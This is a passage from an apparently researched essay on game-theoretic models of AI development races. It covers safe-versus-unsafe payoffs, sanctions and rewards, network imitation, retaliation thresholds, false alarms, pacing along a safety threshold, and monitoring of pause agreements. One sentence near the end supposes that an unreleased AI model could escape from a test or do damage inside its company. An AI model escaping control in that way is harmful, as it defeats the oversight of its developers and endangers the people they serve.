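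The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 in the example, a firm does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78 the game is a stag hunt, in which a firm does better by playing safe if its rival does too, although an industry that mixes the two practices still moves towards the unsafe one. Assurance that others will play safe could therefore help only in that narrow upper range.

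The boundaries describe a long-run average and don't show how fast an industry changes. Suppose *p* is 0.9, well inside the range where safe conduct should prevail, but every firm starts out unsafe. A lone safe firm earns 0.6 a round while its rivals earn nearly 8. Safe firms earn more than unsafe ones only once about 18 of the 100 firms are safe, and with β = 0.1 a lone safe firm's conduct spreads to the whole industry about once in 6,600 attempts. The model still predicts safety because unsafe conduct spreads from one firm through a safe industry far more rarely, but an unsafe industry could stay that way for a very long time.

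Adding competitors makes matters worse. With *N* firms in each race, the lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/*s* and the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(*NH*(*N*)*s*)

where *H*(*N*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With five firms and *s* = 1.5 the upper boundary is 0.94, so almost the whole range of risk above 0.33 becomes a dilemma zone. One unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

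### Why exposure and retaliation do little in a short race

An unsafe firm that is exposed loses that round's income, which is at most 2.4 in the example, but can still win a prize worth 150 a round. Even if it were exposed in every round, the upper boundary would move only from 0.775 to 0.760. Han and colleagues also consider a firm that loses its income for many rounds after exposure, and the short-race boundaries still do not move. In such a race, only a consequence that threatens the prize would deter anyone.

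Retaliation fails for a related reason. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. A firm using this strategy against an always-unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. Both firms then move at the same speed, so the gap never closes and the unsafe firm takes the whole prize. The copier gains only a better round income, about 2 instead of 0.6, and the upper boundary again barely moves, from 0.775 to 0.769.

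### What changes in a long race

A race is long if the market income per round exceeds the prize divided by the number of rounds. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. The table compares the 100-round race with a race so long that the prize no longer matters.

| | All-safe industry earns more if *p* is above | Always-safe strategy spreads if *p* is above | Copying strategy spreads if *p* is above |
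|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, never exposed** | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| **Short, exposed half the time** | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Long, never exposed** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| **Long, exposed half the time** | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Exposure now takes away what the firm is competing for. If others discover unsafe conduct half the time, an unsafe firm's income against a safe rival drops from 2.4 to 1.2, while the safe rival's rises from 0.6 to 1.8. Safe conduct then spreads however small the risk of disaster. Longer penalties also start to matter, because in a long race, losing income for many rounds after each discovery has the same effect as being caught every time. In a medium-length race of 10,000 rounds, catching unsafe firms half the time also lowers the upper boundary from 0.68 to 0.33.

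Copying a rival's last move also works in a long race, because a copier that meets an unsafe firm loses out only in the first round and then earns as much as its rival. This strategy spreads at any risk above 0.25, whereas unconditional safety spreads only above 0.64. Part of this advantage comes from the model's generous assumption that the copier runs no risk of disaster, even though it plays unsafe for nearly the whole race against an unsafe rival. If the copier ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.50.

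The long race also has a dilemma, but the wrong that Han and colleagues see in it is too much caution. When nobody exposes unsafe work and the risk lies between 0.25 and 0.50, copying firms keep the industry safe although all of them would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking there, and that less monitoring can raise welfare. This is the least convincing of their recommendations. Speed does not appear in the formula for the lower boundary of a long race,

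1 − (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b*(1 − *f*²))

because the market pays the same total however fast the firms work. Two unsafe firms earn 2 each instead of 1 only because they save the cost of safety work. The "innovation" that over-cautious firms forgo is therefore just that saving, and welfare in the model means the average payoff of the developers, with nothing for the people a disaster would hurt.

### Sanctions that firms impose on one another

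If only the prize matters in a short race, an effective sanction has to change who wins or when. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race in which safe firms can slow down unsafe ones. Safe firms might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge with the offender. The researchers note that the model suits patent races and vaccine development as well as AI.

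A punishing firm always plays safe itself. Once it has seen its rival play unsafe, it cuts the rival's speed by an amount *d* from the next round on, at a cost *k* to its own speed. Take first the case where the sanction is inefficient and costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, so that *d* equals *k*. The unsafe firm still wins, but it takes longer, so the prize is worth less per round. If it needs *r* rounds, punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe firms when

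*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*)

With *s* = 1.5 and a race of 100 steps, this gives:

| Speed each firm loses | Rounds the unsafe firm needs to win | Punishers spread if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67 | 0.78 |
| **0.75** | 132 | 0.67 |
| **1** | 198 | 0.60 |
| **1.4** | 986 | 0.41 |
| **1.5 or more** | never finishes | 0.33 |

A sanction strong enough to stop the unsafe firm completely eliminates the whole dilemma zone, even though it also stops the punisher. Neither firm then wins a prize against the other, so an unsafe firm can win only by racing another unsafe firm. In ordinary cooperation games, according to Han and colleagues, punishment promotes good conduct only when it harms the punisher much less than the target. In a race, even a punishment that greatly harms the punisher can work, because denying the rival its prize matters more than what the punisher gives up. The punisher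 gives up little in the model, since it was going to lose the race anyway. This result assumes that a firm is willing to stall its own project indefinitely to stall a competitor's.

Even then, unsafe conduct keeps coming back. As long as nobody is unsafe, a firm that always plays safe but never punishes does exactly as well as a punisher. Such firms can therefore replace punishers by chance, and once few punishers remain, unsafe firms spread again. The industry cycles from unsafe firms to punishers to safe firms that do not punish and back to unsafe firms. Sanctions reduce the share of time it spends in the unsafe state.

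### How efficient sanctions over-regulate

Sanctions are dangerous when they barely slow the punisher. Suppose a sanction cuts the unsafe firm's speed by 1, to 0.5 steps a round, and the punisher's by only 0.1, to 0.9. The punisher then overtakes the unsafe firm, finishes after 111 rounds and collects a prize worth 90 a round from a race it would otherwise have lost.

Punishers using this sanction beat unsafe firms at any level of risk, even where fast development is better for all the firms. At *p* = 0.1, each firm earns 69 per round in an unsafe industry and 51 in a safe one, so the sanction lowers each firm's earnings by 18 per round. With *s* = 1.5, this over-regulation occurs roughly whenever the sanction slows the target by at least 0.5 more than it slows the punisher, which is enough to reverse the order in which they finish.

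An inefficient sanction, which slows both firms by the same amount, cannot overshoot in this way, because the threshold never falls below 1 − 1/*s*, the point at which safety becomes better for all the firms. The overshoot arises because sanctioning is itself a way to win the race. Han and colleagues consider only sanctions that safe firms impose on unsafe ones, but mention that a firm could also slow its competitors for selfish reasons, for example with a cyber-attack. A firm that can win by accusing its rivals has as much incentive to make unfair accusations as fair ones, so a real system of peer sanctions would need someone else to check them. Han later reported that punishing only firms that have broken a voluntary pledge largely avoids over-regulation.

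### Why rewards avoid over-regulation, and what they cost

A rewarding firm also plays safe, but it helps safe rivals by raising their speed by *d* at a cost *k* to its own, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Two such firms help each other and both move at speed 1 + *d* − *k*. They are risk-dominant over unsafe firms when

*p* > 1 − (1 + *d* − *k*)/(3*s*)

The reward lowers the threshold only if it raises the recipient's payoff by more than it reduces the giver's. With *d* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

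A safe firm that accepts help without giving any does even better. In the same example, it moves at speed 2 while its helper moves at 0.5, and it wins the whole prize. Firms that reward others are therefore outcompeted by safe firms that do not, and they remain rare in every case that Han and colleagues simulate. They still influence the outcome, because they can replace unsafe firms and then be replaced by safe firms that don't reward others.

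This weakness also prevents over-regulation. When risk is low enough that unsafe development is better for all the firms, ordinary safe firms replace rewarding firms, and unsafe firms then replace the ordinary safe ones, so the industry ends up with the conduct that earns its members the most. Punishers can remain dominant in the same range, because ordinary safe firms have no advantage over them.

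In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find that punishment reduces unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do, except where rewards have a high cost to the giver and are worth far more to the recipient, such as a cost of 1.5 and a benefit of 3 at *p* = 0.75. When punishing and rewarding firms are both present, the punishers accept rewards without giving any and drive the rewarding firms out, so the result resembles punishment alone.

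Based on these results, the group advises that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, because they do little damage if the risk turns out to be low. When the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products, strong sanctions may work better. This advice is sound for rewards and sanctions between competitors, but a government can pay for rewards out of taxes, which avoids the free-riding that drives out firms that reward others.

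### Unequal firms and who copies whom

In the models so far, every firm races against every other. In real industries, some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few, and the small ones watch the large ones. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the same race on networks, where each firm races only against its neighbours and copies only them. The paper compares firms that are always safe with firms that are always unsafe.

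A regular grid in which every firm has four or eight neighbours changes almost nothing. A scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most firms have few, reduces unsafe conduct over much of the dilemma zone in a short race but does not eliminate it. The reduction is greater when a firm's neighbours tend to be linked to one another.

Hubs matter in a short race because a firm's success is the sum of its payoffs over all its races, and hubs are in more races. Suppose the risk *p* is 0.5 and others expose unsafe work half the time, as in the simulations. A firm with four links can earn at most about 300 a round, by playing unsafe against four safe rivals. A hub with 50 links earns more than that whether it is safe or unsafe, so its neighbours tend to copy it. Once they have, a safe hub earns 2,550 and an unsafe hub about 1,900, so the safe hub's practice spreads further. When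 the risk is only 0.1, unsafe hubs earn more and their practice spreads further.

This explanation depends on a hub earning more simply because it runs more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each firm's payoff by its number of links, the industry behaves almost as it does without a network. A safe hub then averages 51 per race and an unsafe small firm that beats safe rivals averages 76, so firms tend to copy the small firm. The favourable result therefore applies to industries where firms judge success by total payoff. The model also assumes that a disaster in one of a hub's 50 races does not affect the other 49, but a large company whose product causes a catastrophe may lose business in every market at once.

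Cimpeanu and colleagues fix a few firms permanently on safe play, starting with the best-connected firms, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting the largest hubs sharply reduces unsafe conduct among the other firms, and each less connected firm converted afterwards has a smaller effect. When the risk is low and speed is beneficial, the same intervention reduces fast development more gradually. In a long race, one committed firm in a thousand, placed at the largest hub, usually makes the whole industry safe, even when the firms would earn more by taking risks.

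Gan was much less hopeful about restraint by a single firm, finding that a lab that slowed alone achieved 27 per cent of what a common limit would. The labs in Gan's model calculate what they gain from speed, and a rival's restraint hardly changes that gain. Small firms on a network instead imitate others, so a hub's restraint changes what they take to be successful practice. The network model may therefore suit the many companies that build products on the leading labs' technology better than it suits the labs themselves.

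### How much depends on the assumptions

The boundaries of 0.33 and 0.78 assume that a disaster ruins only the firm that causes it, that the prize then disappears, and that the runner-up gets nothing. Changing one assumption at a time in the two-firm short race, with *s* = 1.5, gives these thresholds:

| | All-safe industry is better if *p* is above | Safe conduct spreads if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
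| **Original model** | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| **One unsafe firm's disaster also ruins an unsafe rival** | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| **Outsiders lose as much in a disaster as the firm does** | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| **A surviving rival inherits the prize** | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| **The runner-up gets 30 per cent of the prize** | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Han and colleagues test shared disasters and report that the short-race boundaries stay the same, but in their test the damage falls only on a safe rival, which has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. When one unsafe firm's disaster also destroys another unsafe firm's winnings, safety becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk. Harm to outsiders also reduces the lower boundary, but it leaves the upper one unchanged because imitators do not count losses that fall on other people. The dilemma zone therefore grows, and some of what counts as over-regulation in the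 original model would be justified protection of third parties.

As in the earlier nine-round race, much depends on who gets the prize after a disaster. If a surviving firm takes over the prize whenever its rival has a disaster, the dilemma zone narrows to between 0.58 and 0.59. Safe firms then gain from their rivals' accidents, and two unsafe firms lose the prize only if both have disasters. This assumption suits a faulty product, which would usually send a company's customers to a competitor, but not a catastrophe that discredited the whole technology and left no prize to take over.

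The assumption of a single prize is also doubtful. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation, members of the same group say there are hundreds of AI races with different objectives, some between companies and some between countries. In a 2026 review, Han and colleagues concede that models of AI development have concentrated on winner-takes-all contests, although open and proprietary systems may coexist and specialise. They add that the models leave out users, whose trust could speed up or slow down a risky race. Giving the runner-up 30 per cent of the prize narrows the dilemma zone from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.56, so a market with room for several firms needs considerably less intervention than the original boundaries imply.

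Firms in the original model also commit to one fixed strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* relaxes this by adding a strategy that opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. When always playing unsafe carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, always-unsafe firms are the most common. At 60 per cent the new strategy dominates, and at 90 per cent the dominant strategy is to open with a safe move and then copy the rival. Opening with an unsafe move is attractive at intermediate risk because it gives a firm a lead for little added risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one unsafe round carries a risk of about 7 per cent. An industry could therefore look safe most of the time while its members race to get ahead at the start. People who played this race in an experiment also tended to answer a rival's unsafe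 move with one of their own.

All the policy advice depends on knowing *p*, but the group itself points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widespread and hard to control afterwards. A regulator can still decide without knowing the exact risk. Suppose it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Left alone, the firms play unsafe either way and earn 69 or 31, an average of 50. A rule that makes them all safe gives 51, so it is slightly better. If the two possibilities are instead 0.1 and 0.9, the firms would eventually become safe by themselves in the dangerous case, so leaving them alone averages 60 and the rule is a mistake.

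That second result holds only if imitators respond to the true risk. In the model they do, because the payoffs they compare already include the average loss from disasters. Real firms see only what has happened so far. At *p* = 0.9, an unsafe firm that has beaten a safe rival and not yet had its disaster appears to earn 152 a round, compared with 51 for firms in safe races, although its true average is 15. If disasters come late, competitors will copy such a firm at any level of risk, and unsafe conduct can take over the industry before the first accident makes the risk clear.

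## Restraint through the threat of retaliation

Firms that copy successful rivals learn only from what has already happened, but a firm that looks ahead can also avoid unsafe behaviour because it expects its rivals to retaliate. How well this threat deters the firm depends on how much it values the future, how quickly rivals discover cheating and how much is at stake at the end of the race.

### How much the future has to matter

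Suppose the two firms that earn 3 each by playing safe and 1 each by playing unsafe meet round after round with no fixed end, and both follow a trigger strategy with permanent retaliation. With a discount factor of δ, a firm that stays safe earns a stream worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good when

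3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5

The cheat gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 today. In general, the threshold discount factor is the immediate gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's payoff and the payoff from mutual unsafe play, which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

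A firm's discount factor is lower when the race may end soon. A firm that discounts next year's profit by 5 per cent and sees a 30 per cent chance that the race will be over by then has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, so the threat of retaliation restrains it. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent, the factor is about 0.48 and it cheats.

The threat needs no court to enforce it, because mutual unsafe play is itself an equilibrium. But both firms would rather cancel the punishment and go back to earning 3 each, and a firm that expects this has little to deter it from cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can renegotiate after a defection may not carry out a punishment that hurts them too, which in many games limits how much cooperation they can sustain.

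One remedy is for the offender to do its safety work for one round while the other firm skips its own, after which both return to safety. The other firm earns 5 in that round, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. The offender gains 2 in the round when it cheats and loses 3 in the next, so the threat deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3.

### What patience allows

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) showed that trigger strategies work in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single game, if they return to that equilibrium permanently after anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) extended the result to harsher punishments. With these, two sufficiently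 patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff its rival can force on it. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the idea was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

In the two-firm table, an unsafe firm earns at least 1 whatever its rival does, so patient firms can sustain any pattern that gives both an average above 1. Mutual safety is one such pattern. Another is for firm A to cut corners every second round while firm B always does its safety work, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5.

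Some unsafe patterns need less patience than mutual safety. Suppose the firms take turns cutting corners, so that each firm's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, and any departure leads to permanent unsafe play. The firm whose turn it is to be safe gives up 1 now in return for 5 in the next round, and the arrangement holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.25. Firms with δ between 0.25 and 0.5 can therefore take turns cutting corners but can't sustain mutual safety.

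Permanent unsafe play is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, so patience makes mutual safety possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Maskin also studied games with a known last round, where the threat of retaliation breaks down. Cooperation can return if there is a small chance that a player is irrational, for example because it would retaliate no matter how much this harmed it. But they showed that, depending on the kind of irrationality, every outcome that an endless game allows can occur, including the unsafe ones.

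### Hidden cheating and a final prize

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a rival sees an unsafe act before the next round. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for three rounds. The cheat then collects 5 three times before its payoff drops to 1, and staying safe is at least as good only if δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.79. In general, a monitoring lag of *k* rounds requires δ to be at least the *k*th root of 0.5:

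| Rounds before rivals find out | Smallest discount factor that deters |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.71 |
| **3** | 0.79 |
| **6** | 0.89 |
| **12** | 0.94 |

If firms discount the future only because the race may end, these figures mean that retaliation deters shortcuts only when firms expect the race to last at least roughly one and a half times as long as rivals take to discover one. If discovery takes a year, for example, the threat of retaliation cannot deter shortcuts in a race that everyone expects to end within a year.

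A prize at the finish weakens the threat further, because retaliation takes away the cheat's later income but leaves its lead untouched. Suppose the race has a chance *h* of ending after each round and the leader then collects a prize *W*, which level firms split. As in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled, a firm that plays unsafe once stays ahead until the finish, even if its rival retaliates. If *h* is the only reason for discounting, a safe firm expects 3/*h* in income and half the prize, while the cheat expects 5 + (1 − *h*)/*h* and the whole prize. The threat deters cheating only if

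*W* ≤ 4/*h* − 8

In a race that lasts ten rounds on average, the threat of retaliation can deter unsafe behaviour only if the prize is at most 32, which is about as much as a safe firm earns from the market over the whole race. With a prize of 100, the race would have to last at least 27 rounds on average. If firms expect a huge prize within a few rounds, the income they could lose to retaliation is too small to deter them.

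### False alarms

Firms often cannot tell whether a rival has cheated. An accident may be due to carelessness or bad luck, and a sudden advance may come from skipped tests or a good idea. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel with the same difficulty. Its members agree to restrict output but see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member overproduces, but also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

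In this equilibrium nobody cheats, and every member knows that weak demand caused any low price. They carry out the punishment anyway, because if they let low prices pass, each member would gain by overproducing. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week and a breakdown lasts ten weeks, so the cartel breaks down about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

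The same logic applies to the two-firm table. Suppose the firms see only public alarms, such as accidents, and after each alarm both play unsafe for a fixed number of rounds before returning to safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest breakdown that deters cheating depends on how reliable the alarms are:

| Chance of an alarm after cheating | Chance of an alarm when both are safe | Shortest breakdown that deters | Share of rounds spent unsafe |
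|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 5% | 3 rounds | 13% |
| **30%** | 5% | 8 rounds | 29% |
| **60%** | 20% | 8 rounds | 62% |
| **60%** | 30% | none is long enough | 100% |

With these payoffs, a breakdown can deter cheating only if an alarm is more than twice as likely after cheating as after a safe round. Where the threat works, false alarms cause all the unsafe rounds in the last column.

Green and Porter showed that price wars can be part of how a cartel sustains itself, though many observers had taken them as a sign that it was failing. By analogy, a spell of careless racing would not prove that restraint between two developers had collapsed for good. It would do more harm than a price war, which benefits customers, because racing would endanger them, and when it ended the developers would keep the capabilities they had gained.

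Green and Porter also assume that members cannot tell which firm cheated. If an alarm pointed to a particular firm, the others could punish it alone, for instance by making it repay them as described above, and cooperation would not have to break down across the industry.

### Pacing along a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model retaliation in a race where both firms share the danger and can outrun safety research. Each firm's speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total distance it has covered. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. As the more advanced firm moves further above this threshold, the risk of disaster stays the same or rises.

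Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm's profit rises with its own capability, at a rate set by α, and falls with its rival's, at a rate set by β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances its capability by 0.01 raises its own profit by about 2 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 1 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Two pacing firms that are level with each other advance along the threshold at speed *g*, so they face no risk. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is so far behind that waiting would be worse for them than racing. If one firm is ahead, the follower races, and the leader chooses when to slow down so that the follower can catch up.

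If both firms pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β), which is 0.5 when *g* is 0.5. If both race, profits grow at α − β, or 1, until a disaster ends them. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5, to the growth rate, and it exposes both firms to the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh sum up this risk in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. Both firms are better off pacing if the effective hazard is at least

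(1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5

Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that races gets at least the payoff from mutual racing, whatever its rival does, and that payoff is higher than the one from pacing.

Another cutoff determines whether mutual racing is an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, stands on the threshold and faces a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g* it avoids all danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. Slowing down alone pays only if the effective hazard is above

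(1 − *g*)α = 1

The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, the loss of profit growth a firm avoids when its rival also slows down. Of the two strategies, only racing forms an equilibrium when the effective hazard is below 0.5, and only pacing does when it is above 1. Both do when it is between 0.5 and 1.

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, from 0.9 and 1.8 at *g* = 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9. Patience also favours pacing if the danger keeps rising during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the higher risks that come later.

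These results cover strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms respond to everything that has happened so far. This allows trigger strategies, in which both firms pace until either deviates and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to each of them as mutual racing. This holds for a wide range of profit formulas.

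There is no separate condition on patience, unlike the 0.5 in the two-firm table, because rivals see each other's progress immediately. A player that cheats has no time to build a lead before its rival races too, so it gets only the payoff from mutual racing.

As in the folk theorem, the safe outcome need not be the one firms prefer. Between the cutoffs, if firms are patient enough, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Firms are patient enough if the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is less than α. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, a discount rate of 1.2 meets this condition, but a rate of 3 does not.

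### What decides between racing and pacing

Where pacing and racing are both equilibria, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 0.345, so both prefer to pace.

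If one firm starts slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.2 against its rival's 0.1 and a safety threshold of 0.2, it can pace while the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces as well, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. Racing from the start is worth 0.345. The leader therefore does better by slowing down only if the rival paces after catching up, and the model does not determine whether the leader should expect that. Firms can try to influence such expectations, for example by publishing policies that depend on their rivals' conduct.

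Fudenberg and Koh modelled these expectations directly in *Racing to Ruin* two months earlier. Their model has no safety threshold, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In their numerical example, each firm earns 10 per unit of current profit if both stop together and 1.18 if both race until disaster. A firm that stops while its rival never does earns 0.74.

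When news of a stop takes two units of time on average, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, endless racing between two rational firms becomes less and less likely as trust grows. Very little trust is enough for restraint here because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

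Faster news of whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms avoid disaster. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent, the two can stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time, and they can also stop when it takes less than about 0.56. For delays between these values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow is worthwhile only when news is fast enough.

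In the same example, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even when both firms know that the other is rational. In the two-firm table the lag did harm by hiding cheating, but here it does harm by hiding restraint, so a firm that stops gets no response in time.

### Models hidden until release

AI firms often have unreleased models, so rivals see their progress late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. A new model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only once it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race unseen for *L* and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the lead never shrinks.

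If the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)α and mutual pacing beats mutual racing, there is a longest lag *L*\* that pacing can survive. At *L*\*, racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. The table shows *L*\* for α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
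|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1.0 or more** | any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a disaster strikes after 1.1 units of racing on average, so pacing survives a lag of a little over half that time. At a hazard of 1 or more, the danger alone makes racing unattractive against a rival that keeps to the threshold, however long models stay hidden, so firms do not need the threat of retaliation. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

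Fudenberg and Koh don't specify how long a unit of time is. If it is ten years, the firms in their example discount profit at 30 per cent a year and run a 9 per cent yearly risk of disaster while racing, and pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to six years. If the firms put the yearly risk at 6 per cent, the longest lag falls to about eleven months. A small difference in the estimated risk can therefore matter more than a large improvement in monitoring.

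They conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators. The benefit may be larger than in their analysis, which assumes that an AI model creates no risk before deployment. If an unreleased model can escape from a test or do damage inside the company, secrecy increases the danger as well as the cheating firm's lead.

### Changing the assumptions

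In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends from two firms to any number if firms see each other stop immediately, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. In the threshold model, adding firms makes coordination more valuable but no easier. If a third firm cut a rival's profits as much as the second does, mutual racing would bring no growth with α = 2 and β = 1, so mutual pacing would be better at any level of risk. But slowing down alone would still be worthwhile only at hazards above 1, as with two firms, so the range in which the outcome depends on expectations would widen to cover every hazard from 0 to 1.

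Adding firms also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of ten safe firms has a 2.5 per cent chance of setting one off in a round, an alarm sounds in 22 per cent of rounds. In the two-firm example, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent was enough to make firms play unsafe most of the time.

In this model, the threshold rises at a speed *g* that does not depend on what the firms spend, so they can outpace safety research but cannot slow it by neglecting it. In practice, developers pay for much of that research, as the firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' budget model, and a firm that races may take staff and computing power away from it. A lower *g* raises both cutoffs, so racing could become harder to stop once it starts. However, if safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, the threshold stops rising when the firms pause, and waiting for it is pointless.

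Firms also have to agree on where the threshold is. Two honest firms that measure it differently would each think the other was moving too fast, and they would punish each other though neither had cheated, like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel.

Restraint is easier to sustain when a disaster hits both firms equally than when it ruins only the firm that caused it. If it ruined only that firm, the survivor would carry on against a rival that no longer advanced, so each racing firm would have some chance of outliving the other. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard, mutual pacing would then beat mutual racing only above a hazard of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 when the disaster is shared. Firms that expect to profit from a rival's accident therefore need stronger deterrents.

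The model also includes only the firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh mention that pacing would be easier to support if firms took others' losses into account. In the model, both firms prefer to race at a hazard of 0.4, even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster.

In the threshold model, a lead raises profit gradually and nobody wins outright. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies the opposite case, in which a secret lead can be decisive. Two rival countries agree to pause development of advanced AI. Each earns 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and the second does not respond in time, the first earns 3.2 and the second earns 0.6. If the second country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both earn 1.0.

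Advancing in secret stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because the expected payoff falls to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2). At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wants to prevent a breakout, not just make it unattractive, needs far more monitoring.

The longer both countries keep their agreement to pause, the less time there is to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After 12 months of pause, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after 24 months it would take 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

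Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's figures, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If the countries also commit to matching safety research that each can verify, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

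Deterrence reaches its limit sooner when rivals are evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A close race therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce, and it also reduces the safety margins of the racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

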